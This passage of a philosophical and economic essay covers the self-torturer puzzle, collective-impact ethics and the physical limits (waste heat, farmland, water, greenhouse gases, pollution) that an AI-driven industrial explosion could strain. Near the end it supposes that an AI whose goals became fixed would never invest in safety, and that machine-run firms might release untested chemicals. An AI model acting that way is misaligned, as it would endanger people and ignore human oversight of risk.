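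## Why one seller may accept every step and regret the total

The three valleys lost out because the firm could deal with each of them separately. A single owner of all three would have compared the 30 they were worth with the 21 the firm could pay, and refused. But some philosophers argue that even a single seller with no competitors can accept a long series of good offers and end up with a terrible outcome.

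### Paid to turn up the dial

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, but settings far apart feel different, and the highest are agony.

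At the start of every week he can try out the settings and compare them, before the dial goes back to where it was. Each week he notices that one more step makes no difference he can feel and brings in $10,000. He needn't be impatient or weak-willed to accept, and unlike the sellers of the million concessions, he isn't gambling on an unknown limit. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) describes him as willing to return all of it to get back to 0.

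If *a* ≺ *b* means that he would rather stop at *b* than at *a*, his preferences are

0 ≺ 1 ≺ 2 ≺ … ≺ 999 ≺ 1000 ≺ 0.

The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to 1,000. Most theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 also prefers 2 to 0. If the self-torturer's preferences were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0.

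People with such loops are easy to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. After three trades, he has the computer he started with and three dollars less. The self-torturer can't repeat a cycle of trades this way because his dial never turns back. But if somebody offered him a return to 0 in exchange for his fortune, he would accept, and the next week he would have the same reason to turn the dial to 1.

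### A community without free riders

Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) applies the puzzle to environmental damage, which often builds up from individually negligible effects. She argues that even a unified collective, with no conflict between its members, can ruin its surroundings by following well-informed, understandable preferences.

The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives everyday examples in which people get food, flights and air conditioning in return for tiny increases in greenhouse gases. But most of the harm from one person's flight falls on others, so these examples mix Andreou's problem with an ordinary externality.

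For a purer example, in which one seller bears all the damage, suppose 8 billion people decide everything together and share everything equally. Each has 40 years left to live, and each concession shortens every life by 21 minutes, so a million concessions would use up all 40 years. A firm makes its offers in quick succession and pays every person $15 per concession. If a remaining lifetime is worth $10 million, 21 minutes of it is worth about $10, so each offer looks generous. After 999,000 sales, everyone has nearly $15 million and about two weeks to live. They would presumably return all the money to get their 40 years back.

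The communities that sold for $1 million ignored the damage to everyone else. In this case, the firm compensates everyone for the cost of each concession considered on its own, but humanity still ends up with a total it would never have accepted.

A real community would also know less than Quinn's self-torturer. It can't temporarily try setting 900 to find out what life there is like, and some of the damage from the settings it has already passed may not have appeared yet.

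### Picking a place to stop

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. But *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that the standard theory of practical reason doesn't support this plan. If he plans to stop at 300, he will still prefer 301 when he gets there, and he can still have it. On the standard theory, he shouldn't pass up an option he prefers, all things considered, so he should abandon the plan. The same applies to any later plan to stop at 400.

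Several philosophers have therefore tried to show that keeping to a plan can be rational in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman thinks that people who take their plans seriously will ask how they'll feel about the result at the end. Someone who revises the plan every week can foresee agony and regret, which is a reason not to start revising. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and think a person should judge a whole way of making decisions by how well it serves them, then follow it even when a particular action it requires doesn't serve them.

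Their view has an awkward consequence in a case Gregory Kavka invented. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Gauthier and McClennen think that if you did well to form the plan, you should carry it out. Many people find it absurd to make yourself ill when you already have the money. Bratman's argument seems to avoid this consequence, since someone who keeps the million and pours the toxin away has little to regret.

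For a community, the equivalent of a stopping point is a public limit, say 300,000 concessions. The number would be partly arbitrary. A firm could offer double for one more, which would do hardly any harm by itself. The community would have to refuse because it had set a limit, even though the 300,001st concession looked like an improvement. Refusing is hard for a person who remembers making the plan, and harder for people who were born later and never agreed to it.

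One psychological aid to resisting a series of sales is to treat a single sale as a symbol of all the later ones. Robert Nozick suggested that actions can carry the value of what they symbolise. If people see the sale of one field as the loss of all their fields, they may refuse it with horror, and this exaggerated reaction may leave them better off. A community that doubts its resolve could also remove its own power to sell, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

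Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that an exact plan is necessary. They think the self-torturer has a "vague project", one that doesn't succeed or fail at any particular moment. Someone who has a memo to write can browse the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but can't keep doing so all afternoon. They can stop at any point that leaves enough time to write the memo, without believing that the second at which they stopped was special.

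This is plausible for one person, but a community can last much longer. If Quinn's self-torturer refused nine offers out of ten, he would need about 190 years to reach the top of the dial, and he would die of old age while still fairly comfortable. A community could still exist after 190 years, so if firms keep asking, refusing most offers only slows the damage, and at some point the community has to start refusing all of them.

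### Whether every step is worth taking

The self-torturer may also be wrong to want every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jay, whose preferences among three jobs form a loop. He prefers a fascinating job with low pay to a fairly interesting one with decent pay, because the difference in pay seems too small to matter. For the same reason, he prefers the fairly interesting job to a dull one that pays very well. But he prefers the dull job to the fascinating one, because the difference in pay between those two is large. Jay ignores each small difference but cares about their sum. The self-torturer could be doing the same with pain, in which case he wants each step because he treats a small increase in pain as no increase at all.

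Suppose that he could put the cost of the pain in dollars, with *c*(*s*) as the cost of living permanently at setting *s*. The total cost of going from 0 to 1,000 is just the sum of the steps:

*c*(1000) − *c*(0) = [*c*(1) − *c*(0)] + [*c*(2) − *c*(1)] + … + [*c*(1000) − *c*(999)].

If the thousand steps cost more than $10 million in total, at least one of them must cost more than $10,000, and the seller should refuse it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard made the same point about people who waste gas when supplies are short. If their waste is disastrous in total, at least one person's contribution, added to those before it, must do more harm than good.

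As an illustration, let *c*(*s*) be $20 × *s*², so that the pain gets worse faster as the dial goes up.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Cost of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $10,020 |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $20,020 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | None left |

He should stop at 250, where he is $1.25 million ahead. If he keeps selling as long as he is better off than at the start, he will go on to 500 and lose everything he gained. A community could easily make this mistake, because "we're richer than our grandparents, even counting the damage" sounds like a good argument for continuing.

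He should stop even sooner if money matters less to him as he gets richer. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) points out that a few steps may then be worth taking even if a larger number are not worth it on average. To set this complication aside, it describes a device that gives pleasure instead of money. Each turn of the dial brings a short burst of euphoria and a slight, lifelong increase in pain. Concessions can be similar when people spend the payment in a year and live with the damage for decades.

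Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, is willing to grant that each step satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but he denies that the self-torturer always ought to take it. If he is right, a minister could truthfully tell a community that the next concession would be an improvement and still advise against it.

A defender of Quinn can reply that the dollar calculation assumes what it's meant to prove. If neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, the pain doesn't get worse at any step, so there is no small increase for the self-torturer to round down.

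Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that this is impossible. He describes a machine with a thousand switches, each of which slightly increases the current through a victim. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain. If turning on one more switch never changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand on, he is in agony and says so. His answer must change somewhere, so at least two neighbouring states feel different. Kagan credits Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, with a similar idea.

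The change can be very subtle. Kagan suggests that a person might report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. Or two neighbouring states might seem identical side by side, though only one of them feels the same as having the machine off. If so, a community should compare its present conditions with those before the first sale, not just with last year's. The self-torturer can return to setting 0 every week to make that comparison, but a community has only records and old people's memories.

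The humanity that sold its life in pieces of 21 minutes has less of an excuse than the self-torturer, because it can count what it loses. A person may not notice the loss of 21 minutes, but a million such losses add up to 40 years. As the remaining time shrinks, each piece becomes more precious, and humanity should stop selling when people value the next 21 minutes at more than $15. It might fail to stop, but only by adding up its losses incorrectly. Andreou's argument is therefore more convincing for haze, noise or a disappearing countryside than for extinction.

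### Harmless torturers

A household above the aquifer bears only a tiny part of the damage it causes, so even correctly calculating its own interests won't stop it from selling. It might still have a moral reason to refuse, which could depend on how the damage happens. If there is a sharp threshold, one of the million concessions kills all 8 billion people and the rest do no harm. If the damage is gradual, each concession shortens everyone's life by 21 minutes. The average harm per concession can be the same in both cases. The threshold case averages 8,000 deaths per concession, and 21 minutes from each of 8 billion people adds up to about 320,000 years, or 8,000 lives of 40 years each.

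The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In his best-known example, as Julian Sanchez describes it, a thousand torturers each torment one victim. Then the machines are changed so that each torturer's dial slightly raises the current for all thousand victims. No victim can feel what any one torturer does, but together the torturers cause as much pain as before. Parfit thought they acted just as wrongly as when each had one victim.

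Parfit had two explanations. One is that an imperceptible increase in pain is still a harm. Each torturer inflicts a thousandth of a torture on each of a thousand victims, which adds up to one full torture. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Vance (2025) notes that Parfit considered the second explanation less controversial. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, compares it with a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. One person walking across a lawn at night leaves no visible trace, but if everyone did it, they would ruin the garden.

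If the wrongness of a sale depends on the whole set of sales, it doesn't matter how the damage happens. A household that knows enough others are selling does wrong by joining them, whether or not its own sale is pivotal. This view is attractive because participants in a disaster could otherwise excuse themselves by pointing to the others.

But Kagan raises a problem for group duties. It isn't clear how a group's duty passes to its individual members, or what a member should do if it conflicts with a duty of their own. Suppose a household needs the money for a child's operation, and other households' sales will make the Earth uninhabitable whatever this one does. By refusing to sell, the household would avoid taking part in the harm, but it wouldn't help anyone.

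Giving each person an equal share of the blame doesn't help either. Kagan borrows a counterexample from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person could be justified in leaving someone else to die in order to join the four, who didn't need help.

### The chance of making a difference

Kagan's own answer is that a seller might make a difference, and the chance of it is reason enough to refuse. Suppose *n* people act in some way, which does them *g* of good in total and causes *B* of harm once enough of them have done it. If each has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering the harm, the expected value of one person's act is

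*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*.

Whenever the harm outweighs the good for everyone together, it also outweighs it, on average, for each act.

His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher might order 25 more chickens each time he sells 25, rather than one after every sale. Each customer then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens, which averages out to one chicken per purchase.

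Kagan adds a correction that is important for concessions. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, just as he would have if he had sold 66. So no customer made a difference, not even the one who bought the 50th chicken, because someone else would have bought the 50th instead. But if he sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference.

This makes the pivotal concession less special than it sounds. Suppose it takes 600,000 concessions to cross the habitability threshold and firms go on to buy 900,000. If the 600,000th seller had refused, the next sale would have crossed the threshold. Everyone would die and every seller could truthfully claim that refusing wouldn't have prevented it. A refusal saves people only if the final number of concessions, *K*, would otherwise have been exactly the number needed to cross the threshold, *T*. The chance of that is

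Pr(*K* = *T*).

If *T* is equally likely to be any number up to a million, and *K* doesn't depend on it, this is 1 in a million wherever the sales stop, as long as they stop by a million. Kagan's answer then gives the same $80 billion of expected damage as before, so on his view each seller should refuse $1 million. However dangerous the total is, though, a household's refusal helps only if it lowers *K*, and *K* stays the same if the firm buys another site instead.

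Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* that people usually know too much to assume a chance of 1 in *n*. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. There is almost no chance that he will sell exactly 18,001, so one purchase adds practically nothing to what he prints, even though a customer who reasoned as Kagan does could put the chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts at 1 in 5,000.

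Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. For instance, supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to makers of dog food, and ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow. Because of these buffers, a change in one person's shopping is very unlikely to affect the number of animals on farms.

Suppose scientists knew that *T* lay somewhere between 900,001 and 910,000. If sales were going to stop below 500,000, each concession would be harmless, and Budolfson's point would be good news. If sales were certain to pass 910,000, no single refusal would help, and each seller would be just as free to take the money even though the Earth would become uninhabitable.

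But if *K* was equally likely to be any number in the same range as *T*, a refusal that lowered the total by one would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody. The expected damage from each sale would be $8 trillion for the world and $10 million for a community of 10,000. That community should therefore refuse $1 million even if it cared only about its own members. This would be true for the first seller and the last, because only the final total matters. So knowing more about the limit can remove a seller's reason to refuse or make it a hundred times stronger, depending on where people expect the sales to end.

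### When no sale is pivotal

Kagan thinks that all such cases involve triggers, even if there are many small ones. The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees. She calls the general difficulty "the problem of collective impact" in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). As Vance quotes her, some cases have no point at which one more act changes the outcome, because the boundary between one morally relevant outcome and the next is vague. If a fishing village takes too many fish, there may be no exact fish whose removal made a healthy stock unhealthy, and in that case no single catch had even a small chance of triggering the change.

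Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is false. Gunnemyr turns to theories of vagueness to settle the matter. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, one fish is the fatal one, and there is a chance of catching it. If the boundary is indeterminate, Kagan needs another argument.

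However, it would be a mistake to rely too much on the word "healthy". There will be a definite number of fish next year, even though it may be vague whether the stock counts as healthy. Similarly, each person is either alive or dead, even though reasonable people could disagree about whether an Earth that feeds 50 million people is habitable.

Nefsky also has a more general doubt about expected value. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) summarises it this way: an act has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one. She uses Budolfson's buffers to argue against relying on the small chances, and the tiny differences seem too trivial to give anybody much reason to act.

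This doubt is weaker for gradual concessions than it first seems. Nobody would make a great sacrifice to give one stranger 21 minutes, but a community that refuses gives 21 minutes to 8 billion people, which is worth 8,000 lives. Kagan accepts that a harm can be real without anyone noticing it, as long as it doesn't consist only of pain or some other feeling, and a shorter life meets that condition. In the gradual case no concession is pivotal, but each sale certainly does its share of the damage, so buffers are irrelevant and he can condemn every sale more confidently than in the sharp case. Nefsky's objection still applies to concessions that only darken the sky a little, because that damage is entirely in how things look and feel.

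### What "individually rational" can mean

Economists call a deal individually rational if each party does at least as well by accepting it as by refusing it. Premise 2 is only that each sale, considered separately, meets this test. The self-torturer can make a thousand choices that each meet it, at least by his own preferences, and still end up worse off by his own standards. A household that sells once and lives comfortably to old age also meets the test and does well over its whole life, but it may have wronged people who bear the damage and received none of the money.

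A seller's future regret is therefore a good argument against selling only if refusing would prevent that regret. A united humanity could prevent it by stopping at 300,000 concessions and keeping the rest of its 40 years. A household among a million sellers may sincerely regret the total, but refusing would probably not have changed the total and would have left the household with less money.

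## What physical changes could make the Earth uninhabitable

The million concessions in the earlier examples all did the same damage, and the threshold was just a number. Real sites differ in size, and their damage is measured in watts, hectares and tonnes. Premise 4, that the total has a lethal threshold, depends on whether any of these quantities could rise far enough to kill everyone.

Extinction requires conditions in which no group, however rich or well sheltered, can stay alive and raise children. Local damage falls far short of that, because people can move away if, for example, the wells in their valley run dry. If harvests failed across the world, there would be nowhere to move to, and billions could starve because stored grain would last only about four months. But even a famine that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive.

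### How fast industry could grow

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that this rate has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. Growth of 2.3% a year would multiply it by ten every century.

Automated industry might grow much faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, building far more factories would achieve little because nobody would be free to work in them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots did all the work, industry could put nearly all its output into expanding itself. Binder finds that, with the production methods of 2017, output could then double roughly every year. Doubling would take somewhat less than two years with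 construction delays, and 20 months if half of the output went to people.

The early doublings would be slower, because today's economy makes few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double and another two to double again. If it doubled every year after that, it would reach a hundred times its present level in under 11 years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots might double within months, and mentions fruit flies as a sign of how fast advanced machines might one day reproduce. But unlike fruit flies, which can grow on rotting fruit, robots need mines and a chip factory to reproduce.

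None of this means that such growth is likely. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This seems right, so one doubling a year is best treated as a fast case to compare with the historical rate.

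### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The 20 TW they use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

Data centres contribute a tiny part of this. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 0.047 terawatts. That use would have to grow about 42,000-fold to reach a hundred times humanity's current energy use.

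A hundredfold rise in total energy use would add 3.9 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the Earth by about 3 °C, which would be severe but would not cause extinction. Energy use would take about 200 years to grow that much at 2.3% a year, but less than seven years if it doubled every year.

To study larger amounts of heat, Balbi and Lingam use a simple energy balance:

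*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴.

The left side is the heat coming in. *S* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), *A* is the share that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), and *Q* is waste heat. The right side is the heat going out, where *T* is the surface temperature, *σ* is a physical constant, and *τ* describes how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. With no waste heat, the Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. Adding waste heat warms it by

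Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)⁰·²⁵ − 1].

Balbi and Lingam take three dangerous levels of warming from earlier research. The table shows how much energy use would cause each one, and also includes the hundredfold case.

| Warming in the model | What it might do | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
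| 1.2 °C | Severe climate change | 3.9 | 100 times | 203 | 6.6 |
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 20 | 520 times | 275 | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Deadly heat stress over large regions | 42 | 1,080 times | 307 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | Oceans start to escape into space | 172 | 4,400 times | 369 | 12.1 |

The model gives only 1.2 °C for the hundredfold case because it leaves out feedback. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam say their temperatures are probably underestimates for this kind of reason. If each 3.9 watts caused 3 °C of warming, energy use would have to rise only 400-fold to cause 12 °C. But if energy use doubled every year, industry would reach that limit less than 18 months sooner than in the model, so even a large error about the limit would hardly change the date.

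Warming of 12 °C would make much of the tropics deadly, but some people would probably survive in parts of Siberia, Canada and Antarctica, where temperatures would be bearable. An average temperature of 57 °C, as in the last row, would kill nearly everyone without artificial cooling long before the oceans were gone.

Warming may also become self-sustaining before that point. In a hot, humid atmosphere, water vapour can block so much outgoing heat that further warming no longer restores the balance, and the temperature keeps rising. Some climate models put the start of this at 10% to 20% more sunlight than the Earth receives now. Producing the same amount of extra heat would take 600 to 1,200 times today's energy use. This is the best physical support for premise 4, though today's industry is very far from causing it.

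Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, suspect that the limit is closer. They argue that the Earth is already close to the most heat it can shed and that ecosystems under stress can fail abruptly. Abrupt failure is possible, but a warmer Earth radiates more heat, at least until a runaway begins. In one illustration, they assume that AI-run production breaks the limit when it reaches ten times the size of today's human production. Ten times today's waste heat would be 0.4 watts per square metre, only about a seventh of the present greenhouse effect.

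Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI will prevent a lot of waste heat, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. Such savings could at most eliminate the 20 TW that people use now, which is 1% of what an industry a hundred times larger would use.

The warming would be delayed because the oceans absorb heat. Running industry at 2,000 TW for a year would warm the top hundred metres of the oceans by only about 0.4 °C, and by the time the full warming arrived, a fast-growing industry might be several times larger. But the machines produce waste heat only while they run, so the surface would start to cool once they stopped. If everyone survived the warming, this would be the easiest kind of damage to reverse.

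### Solar power and farmland

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atoms. A typical fission plant produces three units of heat for every unit of electricity, including the heat the electricity turns into when used. A fusion plant might be more efficient, but it can't produce less than one unit of heat per unit of electricity.

A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only because it is usually darker than the ground and reflects less light. For a perfectly black panel that turned all sunlight into useful power, Balbi and Lingam calculate that the extra heat would be about 30% of the power. With real panels, which waste most of the sunlight, the extra heat per unit of electricity is roughly

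(*A*₁ − *A*₂)/*η*,

where *A*₁ is the share of light that the ground reflects, *A*₂ is the share that the panel reflects, and *η* is the panel's efficiency. If a panel reflects 10% and has an efficiency of 20%, it adds about half a unit of heat on farmland that reflects 20%, and one and a half units on bright desert sand that reflects 40%. So a firm that builds in the desert to spare farmland may warm the planet more.

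Industry powered by solar panels would run out of land before it overheated the Earth. At 40 watts per square metre, the figure used earlier for the Sahara, 2,000 TW of electricity would need 50 million square kilometres of panels, which is a third of the world's land and slightly more than all its cropland and pasture. Panels on farmland would add about 2 watts per square metre of heat, averaged over the Earth. Fission plants with the same output would add nearly 12 but would take up far less land. A firm's choice of power source therefore largely determines whether it threatens food production or the climate.

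The interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around. Shulman, a researcher known for his work on AI and growth, suggests that capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply a million watts per person. For 8 billion people, this is 8,000 TW. Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would need more than all the land on Earth to supply that much, so industry would need much better panels or have to cover part of the oceans.

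Solar panels could cover all the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometres, after five doublings of today's energy use. The loss would be easy to see by satellite, and food would become expensive well before all the cropland was covered. Workers could remove panels mounted on posts within a season or two, but soil under concrete or full of industrial waste might take decades to recover.

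It would still be hard to starve everyone this way. At the present average of a fifth of a hectare per person, 50 million people would need 10 million hectares, less than 1% of the world's cropland. Nearly every remaining farmer would have to sell, or something else would have to ruin the fields they kept.

People can also make food without fields, for instance by feeding bacteria hydrogen made with electricity. A human body uses about 100 watts. If only a tenth of the electricity ends up as energy in food, feeding 8 billion people would take 8 TW, which is 40% of today's energy use but only 0.4% of what a hundredfold larger industry would use. A machine economy could easily spare enough energy to feed everybody, though that doesn't guarantee that it would.

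### Fresh water

The households above the aquifer sold water for cooling. Evaporative cooling uses about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year for every terawatt of heat. At 2,000 TW, industry cooled this way would evaporate about 26,000 cubic kilometres a year, more than half the flow of all the world's rivers. Most of this water would return as rain, but not necessarily where people had farmed.

A district can lose its water long before industry becomes that large. Pumps can empty an aquifer within decades, and in dry regions rain may take thousands of years to refill it. Farmers would notice early, because they would have to deepen their wells each year.

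The world as a whole can't run out of fresh water, since people can remove the salt from seawater. They now take about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Replacing all of it with desalinated water would require roughly 1.6 TW, plus the energy to pump it inland. This would be expensive for a poor farming district, but it is a small fraction of the energy used by a civilisation that runs on thousands of terawatts. Industry could also cool its plants with seawater or air. A shortage of fresh water could therefore empty whole regions and make a famine worse, but it is unlikely to kill everyone.

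### Greenhouse gases

If AI-run firms burned fossil fuels, greenhouse gases would become dangerous much sooner than waste heat. People now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from these fuels. If that doubled every year for five years, firms would release more in that time than people have in all of history. After eight years of doubling, they would have burned 5 trillion tonnes, roughly all the fossil carbon anyone expects to be able to extract.

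Climate models suggest that burning this much would eventually warm the Earth by 6 °C to 10 °C. That could destroy agriculture in much of the world and submerge coastal cities, but cooler regions would remain. The fuel supply limits this kind of damage, whereas waste heat from nuclear power could keep growing. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but thinks coal and gas could last far longer. He estimates that if industry chose solar and nuclear power instead, it would take closer to two years than one to double.

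Scientists can measure rising carbon dioxide immediately, but the warming follows over decades, and much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Machines can remove it using about 2 megawatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, removing half the carbon dioxide from those 5 trillion tonnes of carbon would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a century. An industry a hundred times larger could supply that energy in a year. Melted ice sheets and extinct species would take much longer to replace, if anyone could replace them.

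### Oxygen

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists oxygen among the resources that might run out but gives no quantities. The atmosphere contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses somewhat less than 40 billion tonnes a year. At this rate, the oxygen would last more than 30,000 years.

Faster growth hardly helps Critch's case, because the fuel would run out before the oxygen did. Burning all 5 trillion tonnes of fossil carbon would consume less than 2% of the atmosphere's oxygen, and burning every plant and animal on Earth would consume far less. People live permanently in a town more than 5,000 metres up in Peru, where each breath contains little more than half as much oxygen as at sea level. To reduce oxygen at sea level to that amount, industry would have to remove some 500 trillion tonnes of it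 from the atmosphere.

A very large machine economy might remove oxygen from the air on purpose, perhaps because oxygen corrodes metal. It would need something to combine the oxygen with, or somewhere to put it. Metal refined from ore wouldn't help, because refining releases about as much oxygen as the metal absorbs when it rusts. The decline in oxygen would be easy to measure years before it became dangerous, and people could make oxygen indoors by splitting water. This limit is the least likely to matter of those considered here.

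### Toxic pollution

Pollution is the hardest limit to estimate, because the lethal amount depends on a substance that may not exist yet. To raise the concentration of a gas throughout the atmosphere to one part per million by weight, industry would have to release about 5 billion tonnes of it, slightly more than the world's yearly output of cement. One part per billion would take only 5 million tonnes. The gas would also have to spread everywhere before it broke down or washed out in the rain.

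An industry hundreds of times larger than today's could release that much of many substances. Most would be harmless at such low concentrations, but firms run by machines might have little reason to test what a new chemical does to people. A chemical could kill people directly or harm their fertility, and if it harmed fertility, the population might shrink for decades before anyone was sure of the cause.

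A delay between pollution and visible harm is especially dangerous when industry is growing fast. Suppose a pollutant takes five years to cause visible harm. If industry grows 2.3% a year, it is only 12% larger by the time people notice. If it doubles every year, it is 32 times larger, and nearly all the pollution ever released is too recent to have shown its effects. If the pollutant also breaks down slowly, stopping immediately would not remove what had already been released, so people could sell the pivotal concession without seeing how it differed from earlier ones.

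Even so, people can live behind filters, and pollution would not kill everyone if it spared even one well-sealed town. It could plausibly cause extinction only if it was lethal and went unnoticed until the people who could have built shelters were already dying or infertile.

### When growth raises the risk

For a danger like this, where nobody knows the threshold, a risk that rises with growth may be the better model. Growiec and Prettner give climate change and toxic pollutants as examples, alongside nuclear war and psychological harm. With their logarithmic hazard rate, extinction is eventually certain. Starting from subsistence consumption, humanity's expected remaining time is

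√(π/(2*εg*)),

where *g* is the growth rate and *ε* sets how dangerous growth is. If *ε* is 0.001, this comes to about 300 years at 1.75% growth and 72 years at 30%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that levels off as consumption grows. Extinction is still certain in the end, since even a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity only another 1,000 years on average.

People can survive indefinitely in a different version, which comes from the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. The yearly risk is

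*m* = *kC*ᵅ*H*⁻ᵝ,

where *C* is consumption and *H* stands for "safety goods", meaning anything that people produce to reduce the danger. The constants *k*, *α* and *β* set the overall level of risk and how strongly it responds to each. If consumption grows at a rate *g* and safety goods grow at a rate *h*, the risk falls over time whenever *βh* is greater than *αg*. The chance that humanity survives for ever is then

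exp(−*m*₀/(*βh* − *αg*)),

where *m*₀ is the risk at the start. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1, the risk starts at 0.1% a year, and consumption grows by 30% a year. If safety goods grow by 32%, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving for ever. If they grow by only 30%, the risk stays at 0.1% and extinction is certain eventually.

In this model, a rich society gradually spends more on safety, so the risk first rises and then falls. Growiec and Prettner worry that an AI whose goals became fixed before anyone discovered the danger would never buy safety goods. With concessions, free riding could have much the same result, because safety goods protect everyone, including those who don't pay for them.

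### Filters, shade and shelters

An industry that grows a thousandfold has to capture 99.9% of its pollution just to release as much as it does today. Chemists can sometimes do this, or find a harmless substitute. Waste heat is harder to limit because it can't be filtered out. More efficient machines produce less heat for the same work, but total heat doesn't fall if firms use the savings to do more work.

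People could reduce the sunlight instead. Balbi and Lingam mention putting reflective particles in the air or a giant shade in space. To cancel the heat from 2,000 TW, a shade would have to block 1.6% of sunlight and cover about 2 million square kilometres. If waste heat kept doubling, the shade would have to double too. After six more doublings, the heat from industry would exceed all the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, so even blocking all of it would not be enough. If the heat doubled every year, shade could offset it for less than six years, and crops and solar panels would fail well before then.

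Moving industry into space would permanently remove its heat from the Earth. Shulman puts the sunlight and cooling capacity available elsewhere in the solar system at about 2 billion times what the Earth offers. But Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, since it has no air or water to carry heat away. Machines in orbit therefore have to radiate their heat. At room temperature, a flat panel that radiates from both sides needs about one square kilometre per gigawatt. Today's data centres would need around 50 square kilometres of panels, and a 2,000 TW industry would need about 2 million square kilometres. Launches also release heat on Earth, so a satellite gives a net benefit only after it has kept more heat off the Earth than its launch released.

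If all of this failed, some people could move into sealed buildings with cooled air, filtered water and food from bacteria. Even at 10 kilowatts each, 50 million people would use only 0.5 TW, a tiny fraction of industry's use by then. Cooling would work in most places at an average of 57 °C, since air conditioners already work at nearly that temperature on the hottest desert afternoons. But the people inside would depend completely on machines. Growiec and Prettner consider the case where an AI that runs everything stops working, and people have to rebuild with their own hands and whatever technology they still understand. They think this may or may not be fatal, but it almost certainly would be on a planet where nobody could survive outdoors.

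The shelters would also have to be ready in time. In the table, at one doubling a year, energy use goes from 100 to 1,080 times today's level in about three and a half years. An industry that can grow that fast could easily build homes for 50 million people, provided that someone ordered them while it was still possible to live outside.

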